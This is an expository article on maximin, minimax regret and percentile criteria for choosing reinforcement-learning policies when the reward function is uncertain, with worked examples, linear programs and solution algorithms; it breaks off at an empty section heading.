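# Percentile, Worst-Case and Regret Criteria for Decisions under Uncertain Rewards

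## Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

Percentile, worst-case and regret criteria are rules for choosing how to act when the decision-maker does not know exactly what counts as success. They come from decision theory and operations research. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to maximise a numerical score, have adopted them because people often specify the score incorrectly. When several scores are possible, a course of action that does well under one may do badly under another, and the agent has to choose before it learns which score is right. It can maximise its worst result (maximin), minimise its worst shortfall against the best available course of action (minimax regret), or maximise the result it reaches with a stated probability (the percentile criterion).

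### Policies and their value

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The process then moves to a next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises.

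The value of a policy under a reward function is its expected total discounted reward:

V = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

This sum has a simpler form, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives in a few lines. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of r(s, a) times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at that step. Since r(s, a) is the same number at every step, one can pull it out and add up the discounted probabilities first. Write f(s, a) for that sum, that is, Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) and so on. These numbers are the policy's occupancy frequencies: how often, in discounted terms, it takes each action in each state. The value is then the dot product of two vectors,

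V = r · f

so it is linear in the reward.

In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent can go from a start state to a good state or a bad one, and from either it returns to the start. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per visit. An agent that always goes to the good state is there at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so with γ = 0.9 its occupancy of that state is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, and its value is also 4.74. If the designer is unsure whether the reward per visit is 1, 3 or −2, the occupancy is still 4.74 because the agent's movements do not change, and the possible values are 4.74, 14.21 and −9.47.

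When the reward is uncertain, a policy can be represented by one fixed vector f, and its value under each candidate reward vector r is the product of f and r. The average of a policy's values over many reward functions therefore equals its value under the average reward function, so an agent that only wants the highest expected value can plan for the average reward alone. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because value is not generally linear in them. To keep that problem tractable, Grand-Clément needs structural assumptions that the reward problem does not require.

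### Why the reward function is uncertain

Textbooks usually take the reward function r as given, but someone has to specify it. Regan and Boutilier explain why this is hard in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. People can readily say that one outcome is better than another but struggle to say by how much, and a reward function needs that amount for every state-action pair. Their example, which divides computing resources between two servers, has 900 such pairs, and a server must run intensive optimisation and simulation to calculate how much it benefits from a single allocation. People may also confuse immediate reward with long-run value, since a state can look good only because of the states it leads to.

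The person who knows the task often doesn't write the reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe domain experts who can express preferences and constraints but leave the engineer to turn them into numbers. They asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions in a small test problem. When the practitioners also saw a score for how well each function matched a stakeholder's ranking of behaviours, the rate at which they chose functions that led to good policies rose by 41%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that reading a reward function is a poor way to judge it.

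Even the reward functions in standard benchmarks can reward unintended behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise reward code. On two tasks for a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters (two of the paper's authors) judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much.

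The alternative to writing a reward function is to infer one from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identified the problem of degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. More data of the same kind does not resolve this, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For a class of problems that favours somewhat random policies, their remedy is to observe behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, but a designer may not have such observations.

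### Reward sets and reward distributions

One of two ways to represent the remaining uncertainty is a reward set, the collection of reward functions still considered possible, with no probabilities attached. It can be as simple as an upper and a lower bound on each r(s, a), as in Regan and Boutilier's experiments. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds the set from feedback. If an optimal expert demonstrates a policy, the set contains every r under which no policy has a higher value than the expert's. If a person ranks one trajectory at least as high as another, the set contains every r that gives the first trajectory at least as much total reward as the second. Further feedback removes more functions, and the functions consistent with all the feedback form the feasible set.

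*Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes every member of that set as an equally plausible candidate for the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the approach to several demonstrators, none of them optimal. According to Lazzati and Metelli, though, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and plan as if it were the true reward, without estimating how much worse the resulting policy might be if it isn't. The criteria compared here are meant to improve on this.

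A reward distribution assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) lists several sources for this distribution. It can be a prior that the agent learned from earlier tasks, or a posterior, calculated by weighting each candidate's prior probability by how well the candidate predicts the demonstrations and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. A reward function that a person wrote can also serve as evidence about the one they meant. The distribution seldom has a usable formula, so in practice a sampling algorithm draws N reward functions from it, and each is given probability 1/N.

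A reward set can show that a disaster is possible, but not that its probability is, say, one in twenty, so a method that needs this number requires another source for it. Lazzati and Metelli say they guard against the worst case because they have a reward set but no distribution over it.

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of variation. When one policy is run many times in a single known process, the total rewards differ because the transitions are random. When many processes are drawn from a distribution and the runs within each are averaged, the averages still differ because the processes do. Value as defined above already averages out the first kind of variation, so both descriptions concern only the second, which here comes from differences in the reward function.

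Another important assumption is that the agent does not see its rewards as it acts, because most of the problem disappears when it does. Grand-Clément describes a process with one state and two actions, exactly one of which always gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that cannot see its rewards can guarantee an expected value of 5 by choosing between the actions with a coin toss at every step. An agent that sees its rewards learns which action is better after one try, and its expected value is 9.5.

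### Regret and the running example

The regret of a policy under a given reward function is the value of the best policy for that function minus the value of the chosen one. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, use the same definition for processes that may differ in their transitions as well. A policy's maximum regret is the largest regret it has anywhere in the reward set. (In the literature on learning by trial and error, "regret" often means the reward an agent forgoes while it is still learning. That is a different quantity.)

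The running example has three possible reward functions, r1, r2 and r3, and three policies, P, M and R. The following table gives the value of each policy under each reward function.

| Policy | r1 (probability 0.90) | r2 (probability 0.05) | r3 (probability 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | −1000 | 20 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | 80 | −20 | 15 |

The simplest process that yields these numbers has a single decision with three actions, so each value is the reward of one action. An example, similar to one that Brown and colleagues mention, is a vacuuming robot that comes upon a floor pattern it has never seen. P cleans the whole room, M hardly leaves the dock, and R cleans while mostly avoiding the strange patch. Under r1, a clean floor is worth a lot and the patch is like any other part of the floor. Under r2, driving over the patch is a disaster, and under r3, a clean floor is worth little.

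Each regret is the best value in the column (100, 10 or 20) minus the policy's own value. The second column below lists the regrets, and the remaining columns give the figures used to compare policies under each criterion.

| Policy | Regret under r1, r2, r3 | Lowest value | Maximum regret | Value reached with probability 0.9 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1010, 0 | −1000 | 1010 | 100 | 41 |
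| M | 90, 0, 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| R | 20, 30, 5 | −20 | 30 | 80 | 71.75 |

Maximin picks M because its lowest value, 10, is higher than the other policies' lowest values of −20 and −1000. Lutz and colleagues observe that most work on robust planning has used this criterion. Minimax regret picks R, which never falls more than 30 short of the best policy, while M falls 90 short if r1 is true. The percentile criterion needs a probability η, and at η = 0.9 it picks P, whose value is 100 with probability 0.9. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* presents the percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the unknown parameters.

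An agent that maximises expected value also picks R here, but this agreement with minimax regret depends on the probabilities. If they were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the expected value of P would rise to 88.2, above 78.35 for R. Minimax regret would still pick R, because the maximum regrets don't depend on the probabilities.

These comparisons are between pure policies, each of which is one of the three rows. An agent may also choose between the rows at random, which changes some of the answers. The discussion of minimax regret covers this case.

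### What a bound can mean

Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach does not offer "a bound on performance". Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the number the approach produces as a performance guarantee that holds with the stated probability. The apparent contradiction comes from different ideas of what a bound is.

A guarantee can be a lower bound on value or an upper bound on regret. Policy M has a value of 10 under all three reward functions. Policy R has a maximum regret of 30, so no other policy would do better by more than 30 under any of them. This does not ensure a good outcome, since R has a value of −20 under r2. Deriving a lower bound on value from a regret bound also requires knowing how much was achievable. The best value in the table is at least 10 under every reward function, so a maximum regret of 30 implies a value of at least 10 − 30 = −20, which is R's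 worst value. Similarly, the best value never exceeds 100, so M's value of 10 implies a regret of at most 90. Both bounds are exact here, but such conversions are loose in general, because the reward function on which a policy does worst need not be the one on which the best policy does worst.

Either kind of bound can also be probabilistic. For example, P has a value of at least 100 with probability 0.9, and a regret of zero with probability 0.95, since it is the best policy under both r1 and r3. Regan and Boutilier are right that this does not limit the value or regret the rest of the time, but it is still a guarantee if the probabilities are right. The bounds without probabilities are guaranteed only if the true reward function is in the set. If it is a fourth function that nobody considered, M's bound of 10 and R's bound of 30 may not hold.

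The choice between M and R depends on whether a guarantee should cover the value an agent obtains or its loss relative to the best it could have done. The case for P depends on how much the outcomes outside the percentile matter. Here, the criterion at η = 0.9 ignores a one-in-twenty chance of −1000. The case for P also depends on whether one can trust the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

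## Maximin: the highest guaranteed value

Maximin picks policy M in the running example because M's value never falls below 10. In terms of occupancy frequencies, a maximin agent looks for

max over f of min over r of r · f

where f ranges over the occupancy frequencies that policies can produce, and r over the reward set.

### A floor that needs no probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the rule a general form. An experimenter has to make a decision, such as whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting a sample, and knows only that the true probability distribution of the observations belongs to some class. Each way of deciding has a risk under each distribution: the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the observations. Wald's minimax solution is the one whose largest risk is smallest. If losses count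 as negative values, this is the same as maximising the lowest value. (In his examples a correct decision has a loss of zero, so his losses resemble regret.)

An experimenter who knew the probability of each distribution could minimise the average risk instead. Wald argued that in many problems one cannot assume such probabilities exist, and that when they do, the experimenter usually does not know them.

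The same argument applies to an agent that has only a reward set. M's value is at least 10 under each of the three reward functions, so its expected value is also at least 10, whatever probabilities one assigns to them. Two people who disagree about how likely r2 is can still agree on this minimum and that no other policy guarantees as much.

Wald treated the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The experimenter chooses how to decide, and Nature chooses the true distribution. Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it reasonable enough to act as if it did.

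In some problems, only the lowest value matters. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) describes a hypothetical competition for welding robots with three judges, one scoring speed, one power consumption and one precision. Any judge can eliminate a robot, so its designer should maximise the lowest of the three scores, even without being pessimistic about the judges.

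### Solving the game by linear programming

Suppose that the agent picks a policy, and an opponent who knows the policy then picks the reward function that gives it the lowest value. The minimum is awkward to optimise directly, because the worst reward function changes as f changes. But each value r · f is linear in f, so one can replace the minimum with a new variable t that may not exceed any of the values. For a finite reward set r1, …, rK, the result is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve:

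maximise t, subject to

- t ≤ rₖ · f for every k from 1 to K
- Σₐ f(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ Pr(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′) for every state s, where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′)
- f(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a)

The solver raises t until it equals the lowest of the K values. The equation for each state s ensures that some policy can produce f. It requires the discounted number of visits to s to equal μ(s), the probability of starting there, plus the discounted number of arrivals. Dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a there.

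Grand-Clément shows that the agent gains nothing by also considering past states and actions, because for any policy that does so, some policy that uses only the current state has the same occupancy frequencies. That policy may have to randomise. In the process described earlier, where exactly one of two actions gives a reward of 1, always taking the same action guarantees 0 and tossing a coin guarantees 5. Randomising does not help in the running example, because M is the best policy under r2 and mixing in P or R would lower the value there.

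By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value if the opponent commits first to a probability for each reward function. Wald calls the opponent's best choice a least favourable distribution, and a maximin policy maximises expected value under it. A maximin agent therefore acts like an expected-value maximiser with a very pessimistic reward distribution. In the running example, one such distribution gives r2 a probability of 1.

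Infinite reward sets are often manageable too. If linear inequalities define the set, Grand-Clément obtains another linear program. The problem is easier still when each r(s, a) has its own lower and upper bounds. Occupancy frequencies are never negative, so setting every reward to its lower bound is a worst case for any policy, and the agent only has to solve an ordinary planning problem with those rewards. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) also takes the worst case separately for each state-action pair, but for an agent that estimates its rewards from samples. It uses the lowest mean reward over a set of distributions around the estimate. Once the number of samples n is large enough, the error in this lowest mean is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by √n.

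When the same unknown quantity affects the rewards in several states, the right action in one state can depend on where else the agent might have started. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has a single decision and an unknown number u between 0 and 1. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 − u. In state B, the agent can decline a bet and receive 0, or accept it and receive 2u − 1. An agent that is sure to start in B should decline, because accepting could give a reward of −1. But if a coin toss decides between A and B, always declining guarantees only 0, since the reward in A is 0 when u = 1. Accepting the bet half of the time guarantees an expected reward of 0.25, because the bet's reward rises as the reward in A falls.

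### The double oracle method

The linear program includes every state-action pair and every candidate reward function, so it becomes slow for large problems. McMahan, Gordon and Blum wanted to plan a robot's path past hidden sensors. Each possible sensor placement gives a different set of negative rewards, and the robot cannot tell when a sensor detects it.

Their double oracle algorithm needs one subroutine that finds the best policy for a fixed reward function and another that finds the worst reward function for a fixed policy. It starts with a single policy and a single reward function, and then repeats three steps:

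1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only the policies and reward functions found so far, with randomisation allowed.
2. Find the best policy against the opponent's solution and add it to the game. If the opponent randomises, an ordinary planner can use the average reward.
3. Find the worst reward function for the agent's solution and add it to the game.

The algorithm stops when neither search produces anything new. In each round, the value found in step 2 is an upper bound on what the agent can guarantee, and the value found in step 3 is one it can already guarantee. The gap between them limits the error from stopping early.

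In the running example, the algorithm might start with P and r1. The worst reward function for P is r2, and the best policy under r2 is M. In the small game with P, M, r1 and r2, the agent chooses M and the opponent can choose r2. Both bounds are then 10, so the algorithm stops without adding R or r3.

McMahan and colleagues tested the double oracle algorithm on a map of a university hall. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm took 18.3 seconds, while a commercial solver took 8,713 seconds to solve the linear program. The solver was short of memory in that test, which exaggerates the gap, but the algorithm was also faster on a 54 × 45 grid with 32 placements, taking 1.9 seconds compared with the solver's 56.8.

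If the robot could detect the sensors, it might check a path before following it, and planning for such observations is much harder. However, Grand-Clément proves that observing rewards does not raise the guarantee if the reward set contains every weighted average of its members. With such a set, the opponent in the process with two actions could give both actions a reward of 0.5. The agent would learn nothing from its rewards, and its guarantee would be 5, the same as for an agent that cannot see them.

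### Uncertain transitions

Robust Markov decision processes apply maximin to transition probabilities, which people usually have to estimate from data. In the model of Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, each state-action pair has its own set of possible distributions over the next state, and an opponent picks the worst one. Iyengar assumes that the opponent's choice at one pair does not limit its choices later, a property called rectangularity. The agent can then calculate the guaranteed value V(s) of each state from the values of the states that may follow it:

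V(s) = max over a of min over p of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here p ranges over the set for the pair (s, a). In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui derived a similar recursion and found types of set for which it takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning.

Independence matters because the recursion finds the worst case in each state separately. If the same unknown quantity governs two states, the recursion may combine a worst case for one with an incompatible worst case for the other. Grand-Clément shows that without independence, even finding the lowest value of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. The best policy may also have to depend on the past, since earlier transitions can reveal what the opponent chose.

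Assuming independence where it does not hold makes an agent more cautious than necessary. Suppose one unknown number describes how slippery a floor is. An opponent who can choose a new value in every state can make the floor slippery where the robot needs grip and rough where it needs to slide. Iyengar acknowledges that such an opponent is not always an appropriate model.

### Inverse Reward Design

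Maximin does not use probabilities, but it can be applied to rewards sampled from a distribution. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) does this for hand-written reward functions, which it calls proxies and treats as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers write a proxy with particular environments in mind, so it may be weak evidence about what they would want elsewhere.

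The method assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass, and that the true weights w are unknown. It also assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let φ be the expected feature totals of an agent that plans with the proxy in that environment. The posterior probability of the weights w is then proportional to

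P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability, and a larger β means the designer is better at choosing proxies. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, so that weights do not gain probability merely by giving every behaviour a high reward. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for instance with a sample of proxies.

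In the main experiment, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt to grass and has in mind a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. No path on the training map crosses lava, so the weight on lava affects neither w · φ nor Z(w), and the proxy gives the robot no information about that weight. Some of the sampled rewards therefore penalize lava heavily. The robot plans for the worst sample, and it entered lava less often than a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward.

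The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had matched in training gave different readings for lava, one registering it as grass and the other as a target. The robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one. In a harder test, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numerical features for each cell. The method still worked well when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those features. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for a target.

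Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of taking the worst case. One uses a single worst sample for the whole path, as in the maximin formula. The other picks the worst sample separately at each step, so the grass penalty can come from one sample and the lava penalty from another. The second way is more pessimistic, for the same reason that assuming independence is more pessimistic in the transition problem, but it worked more reliably. They suspect this is because a small set of samples seldom includes one that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

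Before taking the minimum, the method has to subtract a baseline from each sampled reward. The proxy provides evidence about which paths are better than others but not about where zero lies, and the worst case depends on the zero point. Suppose path A is worth 12 under the first sample and 4 under the second, while path B is worth 2 and 6. Worst-case planning picks A, because its minimum is 4 and B's is 2. Subtracting 2 from both paths' values under the first sample and 6 under the second leaves the difference between the paths unchanged within each sample. But A is now worth 10 and −2, B is worth 0 and 0, and the planner picks B. The baseline that worked best in a preliminary comparison was the value of the average features seen in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure. Using the value of the starting state instead makes it tend to stay where it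 is.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and later work changed how the agent uses the posterior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines separate proxies for several environments and then plans for the average reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) ask the designer for more information. Brown and colleagues replaced the single worst sample with an average over the worst fraction of the distribution.

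### Is maximin too conservative?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also miss good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". Brown and colleagues object that a vacuuming robot that plans for the worst would avoid any patch of floor with an unfamiliar pattern. In the running example, a robot that plans for the worst follows M, whose expected value is 10, although R's is 71.75. If r3 keeps its probability of 0.05, an agent that maximises expected value would choose M only if r2 had a probability of at least 0.67, compared with 0.05 in the example.

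Maximin also doesn't limit how much the agent gives up, which is 90 for M under r1. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) looks for policies that keep this loss small under every plausible combination of rewards and transitions, while leaving a choice of actions in each state.

A defender of maximin can reply that the problem is an overly wide reward set. r2 belongs in the set only if it is a serious possibility, and in that case the robot has good reason to stay off the strange patch. Nilim and El Ghaoui make a similar point about transitions. They argue that using a separate interval for each probability represents statistical uncertainty poorly and can lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets of models under which the observed data are sufficiently likely.

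A better set helps, but the result can be very sensitive to which rewards it includes. Without r2, the lowest values of P, M and R are 20, 10 and 15, so maximin switches from M to P, which has a value of −1000 under r2. It doesn't choose R in either case.

With sampled rewards, the boundary depends partly on the number of samples. Given the probabilities in the example, ten samples include r2 about 40% of the time, so an agent that plans for the worst of ten samples would choose M that often and P otherwise. A hundred samples include r2 more than 99% of the time, so the agent would almost always choose M. The agent's caution then depends on a number that people may have chosen to save computing time.

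A more principled boundary needs a rule for how unlikely a reward function must be before one leaves it out, and such a rule is hard to state without probabilities. For transitions, Iyengar builds the sets from confidence regions, whose confidence level the designer chooses. Grand-Clément's notes include an exercise to prove that the policy then reaches its guaranteed value with at least the probability that the data produce a set containing the true transition probabilities. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated probability, as it does under the percentile criterion, although here the probability concerns the data used to build the set.

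## Minimax regret: the smallest guaranteed loss

Policy M guarantees a value of 10, but an agent that follows it gives up 90 if r1 is the true reward function. Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest such loss. The statistician Leonard Savage (1951) introduced the criterion in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, his review of Wald's book. He proposed applying Wald's rule to the difference between what a decision yields and what the best decision would have yielded.

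Wald's framework allowed this. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Wald thought that neither mathematics nor statistics determines the shape of the loss function, and that the loss could often be a sum of money. But measuring loss in money can lead to a different choice than measuring it as the shortfall from the best decision. In the running example, the first leads to M and the second to R.

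Regan and Boutilier point out that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. Savage preferred personal probabilities, which express a person's degrees of belief, and tried to use them to justify the standard statistical methods of the time. The attempt failed, and in the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods.

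### The definition and its guarantee

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier applied the criterion to Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards. In terms of occupancy frequencies, the agent looks for

min over f of max over r of max over g of (r · g − r · f)

where g, like f, ranges over the occupancy frequencies that policies can produce. The three stages of their definition run from the inside out. The maximum over g gives the regret of f under r, the maximum over r gives the maximum regret of f, and the smallest maximum regret that any f achieves is the minimax regret.

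Like maximin, minimax regret can be seen as a game. The agent picks f, and an opponent then maximizes the agent's loss by picking a reward function and the best policy for that function.

Suppose that the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ. Then for every r in the reward set and every policy g,

r · g ≤ r · f + δ

No policy beats the chosen one by more than δ under any reward function in the set. Every policy has such a guarantee with its own δ, and the minimax regret policy has the smallest. The guarantee also means that even learning the true reward function before acting would raise the agent's value by at most δ.

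Among the three pure policies in the running example, R has the smallest maximum regret, 30. The agent can lower this by choosing R with probability 0.9 and M with probability 0.1.

| Policy | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Regret under r3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| R | 20 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| R with probability 0.9, M with probability 0.1 | 27 | 27 | 5.5 | 27 |

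Mixing helps because R does worst under r2, where M does best. No other mixture has a maximum regret below 27. If r1 has probability 0.3 and r2 has probability 0.7, the expected regret is 27 for M, 27 for R and 707 for P. Every mixture of the three therefore has an expected regret of at least 27, and its maximum regret can't be lower than its expected regret.

The 27 is an average over the agent's random choice. If r1 is true and the agent picks M, it loses 90. Someone who will run the policy only once may therefore prefer R, which never loses more than 30 in this example.

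### A list of reward functions

Minimax regret is easy to compute when the reward set is a finite list r1, …, rN, such as a set of sampled rewards. The best value under each reward function doesn't depend on which policy the agent chooses, so one can calculate it in advance. This means solving N ordinary planning problems, which give the best values v1, …, vN. A single linear program then finds the policy:

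minimise δ, subject to

- vₖ − rₖ · f ≤ δ for every k from 1 to N
- the same conditions on f as in the maximin program, which ensure that some policy can produce it

The program has one variable for each state-action pair, plus δ. It differs from the maximin program only in using each value's shortfall from the best value achievable under that reward function.

That difference removes a problem with Inverse Reward Design, where worst-case planning needed a baseline for each sampled reward. In that example, path A was worth 12 and 4 under the two samples, and path B was worth 2 and 6. A's regrets are therefore 0 and 2, and B's are 10 and 0. Subtracting a constant from both paths under one sample lowers the best value by the same constant, so the regrets don't change and A has the smaller maximum regret with any baseline. However, multiplying one sampled reward by a constant does change the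 regrets, and so does adding or removing policies. Both are objections to the criterion, and they are discussed again below, where value and loss are compared.

The bound δ also holds for any weighted average of the N sampled reward functions. The best value under r is the maximum of many linear functions of r, which makes regret a convex function of r. The regret under a weighted average of reward functions is therefore at most the weighted average of their regrets, which is at most δ. The linear program gives no guarantee for other reward functions, and how well the N samples represent the whole distribution is a separate statistical question.

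### A continuous reward set

Regan and Boutilier consider reward sets defined by linear inequalities, such as an upper and a lower bound on each r(s, a). These sets contain infinitely many reward functions, so the linear program would need infinitely many constraints of the form r · g − r · f ≤ δ. Because regret is convex in r, the program needs only one constraint for each corner of the set, with g given by the best policy for that corner. But a problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards, and if each has two bounds, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than 10¹⁵.

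Their solution is constraint generation, which adds constraints only when they turn out to matter:

1. Solve a master problem, which is the linear program above with a short list of reward functions and their best values. This gives a policy f.
2. Solve a subproblem, which searches the whole reward set for the reward function that gives f the largest regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the δ from the master problem, stop. Otherwise, add the reward function to the list and return to step 1.

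As in the double oracle method, each round gives bounds on the answer. Here the master problem gives the lower bound and the subproblem gives the upper bound. In the experiments, the gap between them shrank quickly at first.

In the running example, suppose the list starts with r1 alone. The master problem selects P with a δ of 0. The subproblem finds that P has a regret of 1010 under r2, so r2 is added to the list. The master problem then selects the mixture of R and M with a δ of 27. The subproblem finds no regret above 27, so the procedure stops without adding r3.

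The master problem is fast to solve, and nearly all of the computing time goes into the subproblem. With maximin and separate bounds on each reward, the worst case for any policy was every reward at its lower bound. That doesn't work for regret, because low rewards everywhere would also lower the best value. If the opponent's policy g were known, the worst reward function r would have high rewards wherever g goes more often than f and low rewards wherever g goes less often. If r were known, finding g would be ordinary planning. But the opponent chooses both, so the product r · g multiplies two unknowns. This makes the problem non-convex, and a method that improves r and g in turn can get stuck at a pair that is not the worst.

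Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by writing the opponent's value in terms of V(s), the best value obtainable from state s, and Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) has to equal the largest Q(s, a). In ordinary planning, one can require V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action and then minimise V, which pushes V(s) down to the largest of these values. The opponent maximises V instead, so V(s) needs an upper limit too. The limit is the Q-value of the action that the opponent takes in s, and the program has to choose which action that is. For this it uses a variable I(s, a) that equals 1 for the opponent's action and 0 for the others, with the constraint

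V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + L (1 − I(s, a))

The constant L is large enough that the constraint has no effect when I(s, a) is 0. Each I(s, a) must be an integer, so the subproblem is a mixed-integer program with one integer variable for each state-action pair, and solving time can grow very quickly.

Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 turns the problem back into a linear program. The solution still contains a valid reward function, but it may not be the worst one, so the calculated regret can be too low and δ is no longer a guarantee. In tests on small random problems, the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

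*Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that computing the minimax regret strategy is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method for all such problems. The simple method for a finite list still works because one can check every reward function in the list, but a few dozen inequalities can define a set with far too many corners to check.

### Nondominated policies

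Another way to avoid the integer variables is to list the opponent's policies in advance. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is the best for at least one reward function in the set. The opponent always plays the best policy for the reward function it picks, so it needs only nondominated policies. For each nondominated policy, a small linear program finds the reward function that gives that policy the largest advantage over f. The largest of these advantages is the maximum regret of f.

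Xu and Mannor had already used these policies for the agent's side too, in one large linear program that finds the best way to randomise among them. This works if the reward set contains all weighted averages of its members. In the running example, R is not the best policy under r1, r2 or r3, and an agent that could mix only P and M would have a maximum regret of about 83. But under an equal average of r1 and r2, R is worth 30, M 10 and P −450, so R is nondominated once the set includes such averages.

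To find the nondominated policies, Regan and Boutilier start a list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. They consider each small change to a listed policy, in which the agent takes a different action once and follows the old policy afterwards. They use a linear program to search for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, they find the best policy for that reward function and add it to the list. The list is complete when no such reward function exists for any small change to any listed policy.

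The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers describe the reward function. With rewards that depended on two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11. In problems with 64 states, increasing the number of reward parameters had a much larger effect:

| Reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
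|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

An incomplete list of policies may be good enough. Regan and Boutilier prove that if, for every reward function in the set, some policy on the list comes within ε of the best value, the calculated minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and the maximum regret of the resulting policy is at most 2ε above the smallest possible. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the error in the minimax regret below 2%. Finding these policies took less than two hours, but each minimax regret calculation then took less than half a second.

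Their original method did not calculate ε as it ran, so a user could not tell how good an incomplete list was. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solve this by always adding the policy that most reduces the error, which bounds the error at every step. They also drop policies that new information about the reward rules out. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) start from the fact that each nondominated policy is best in one region of the reward set. Their algorithm moves between regions across shared boundaries, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster.

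### Uncertain transitions

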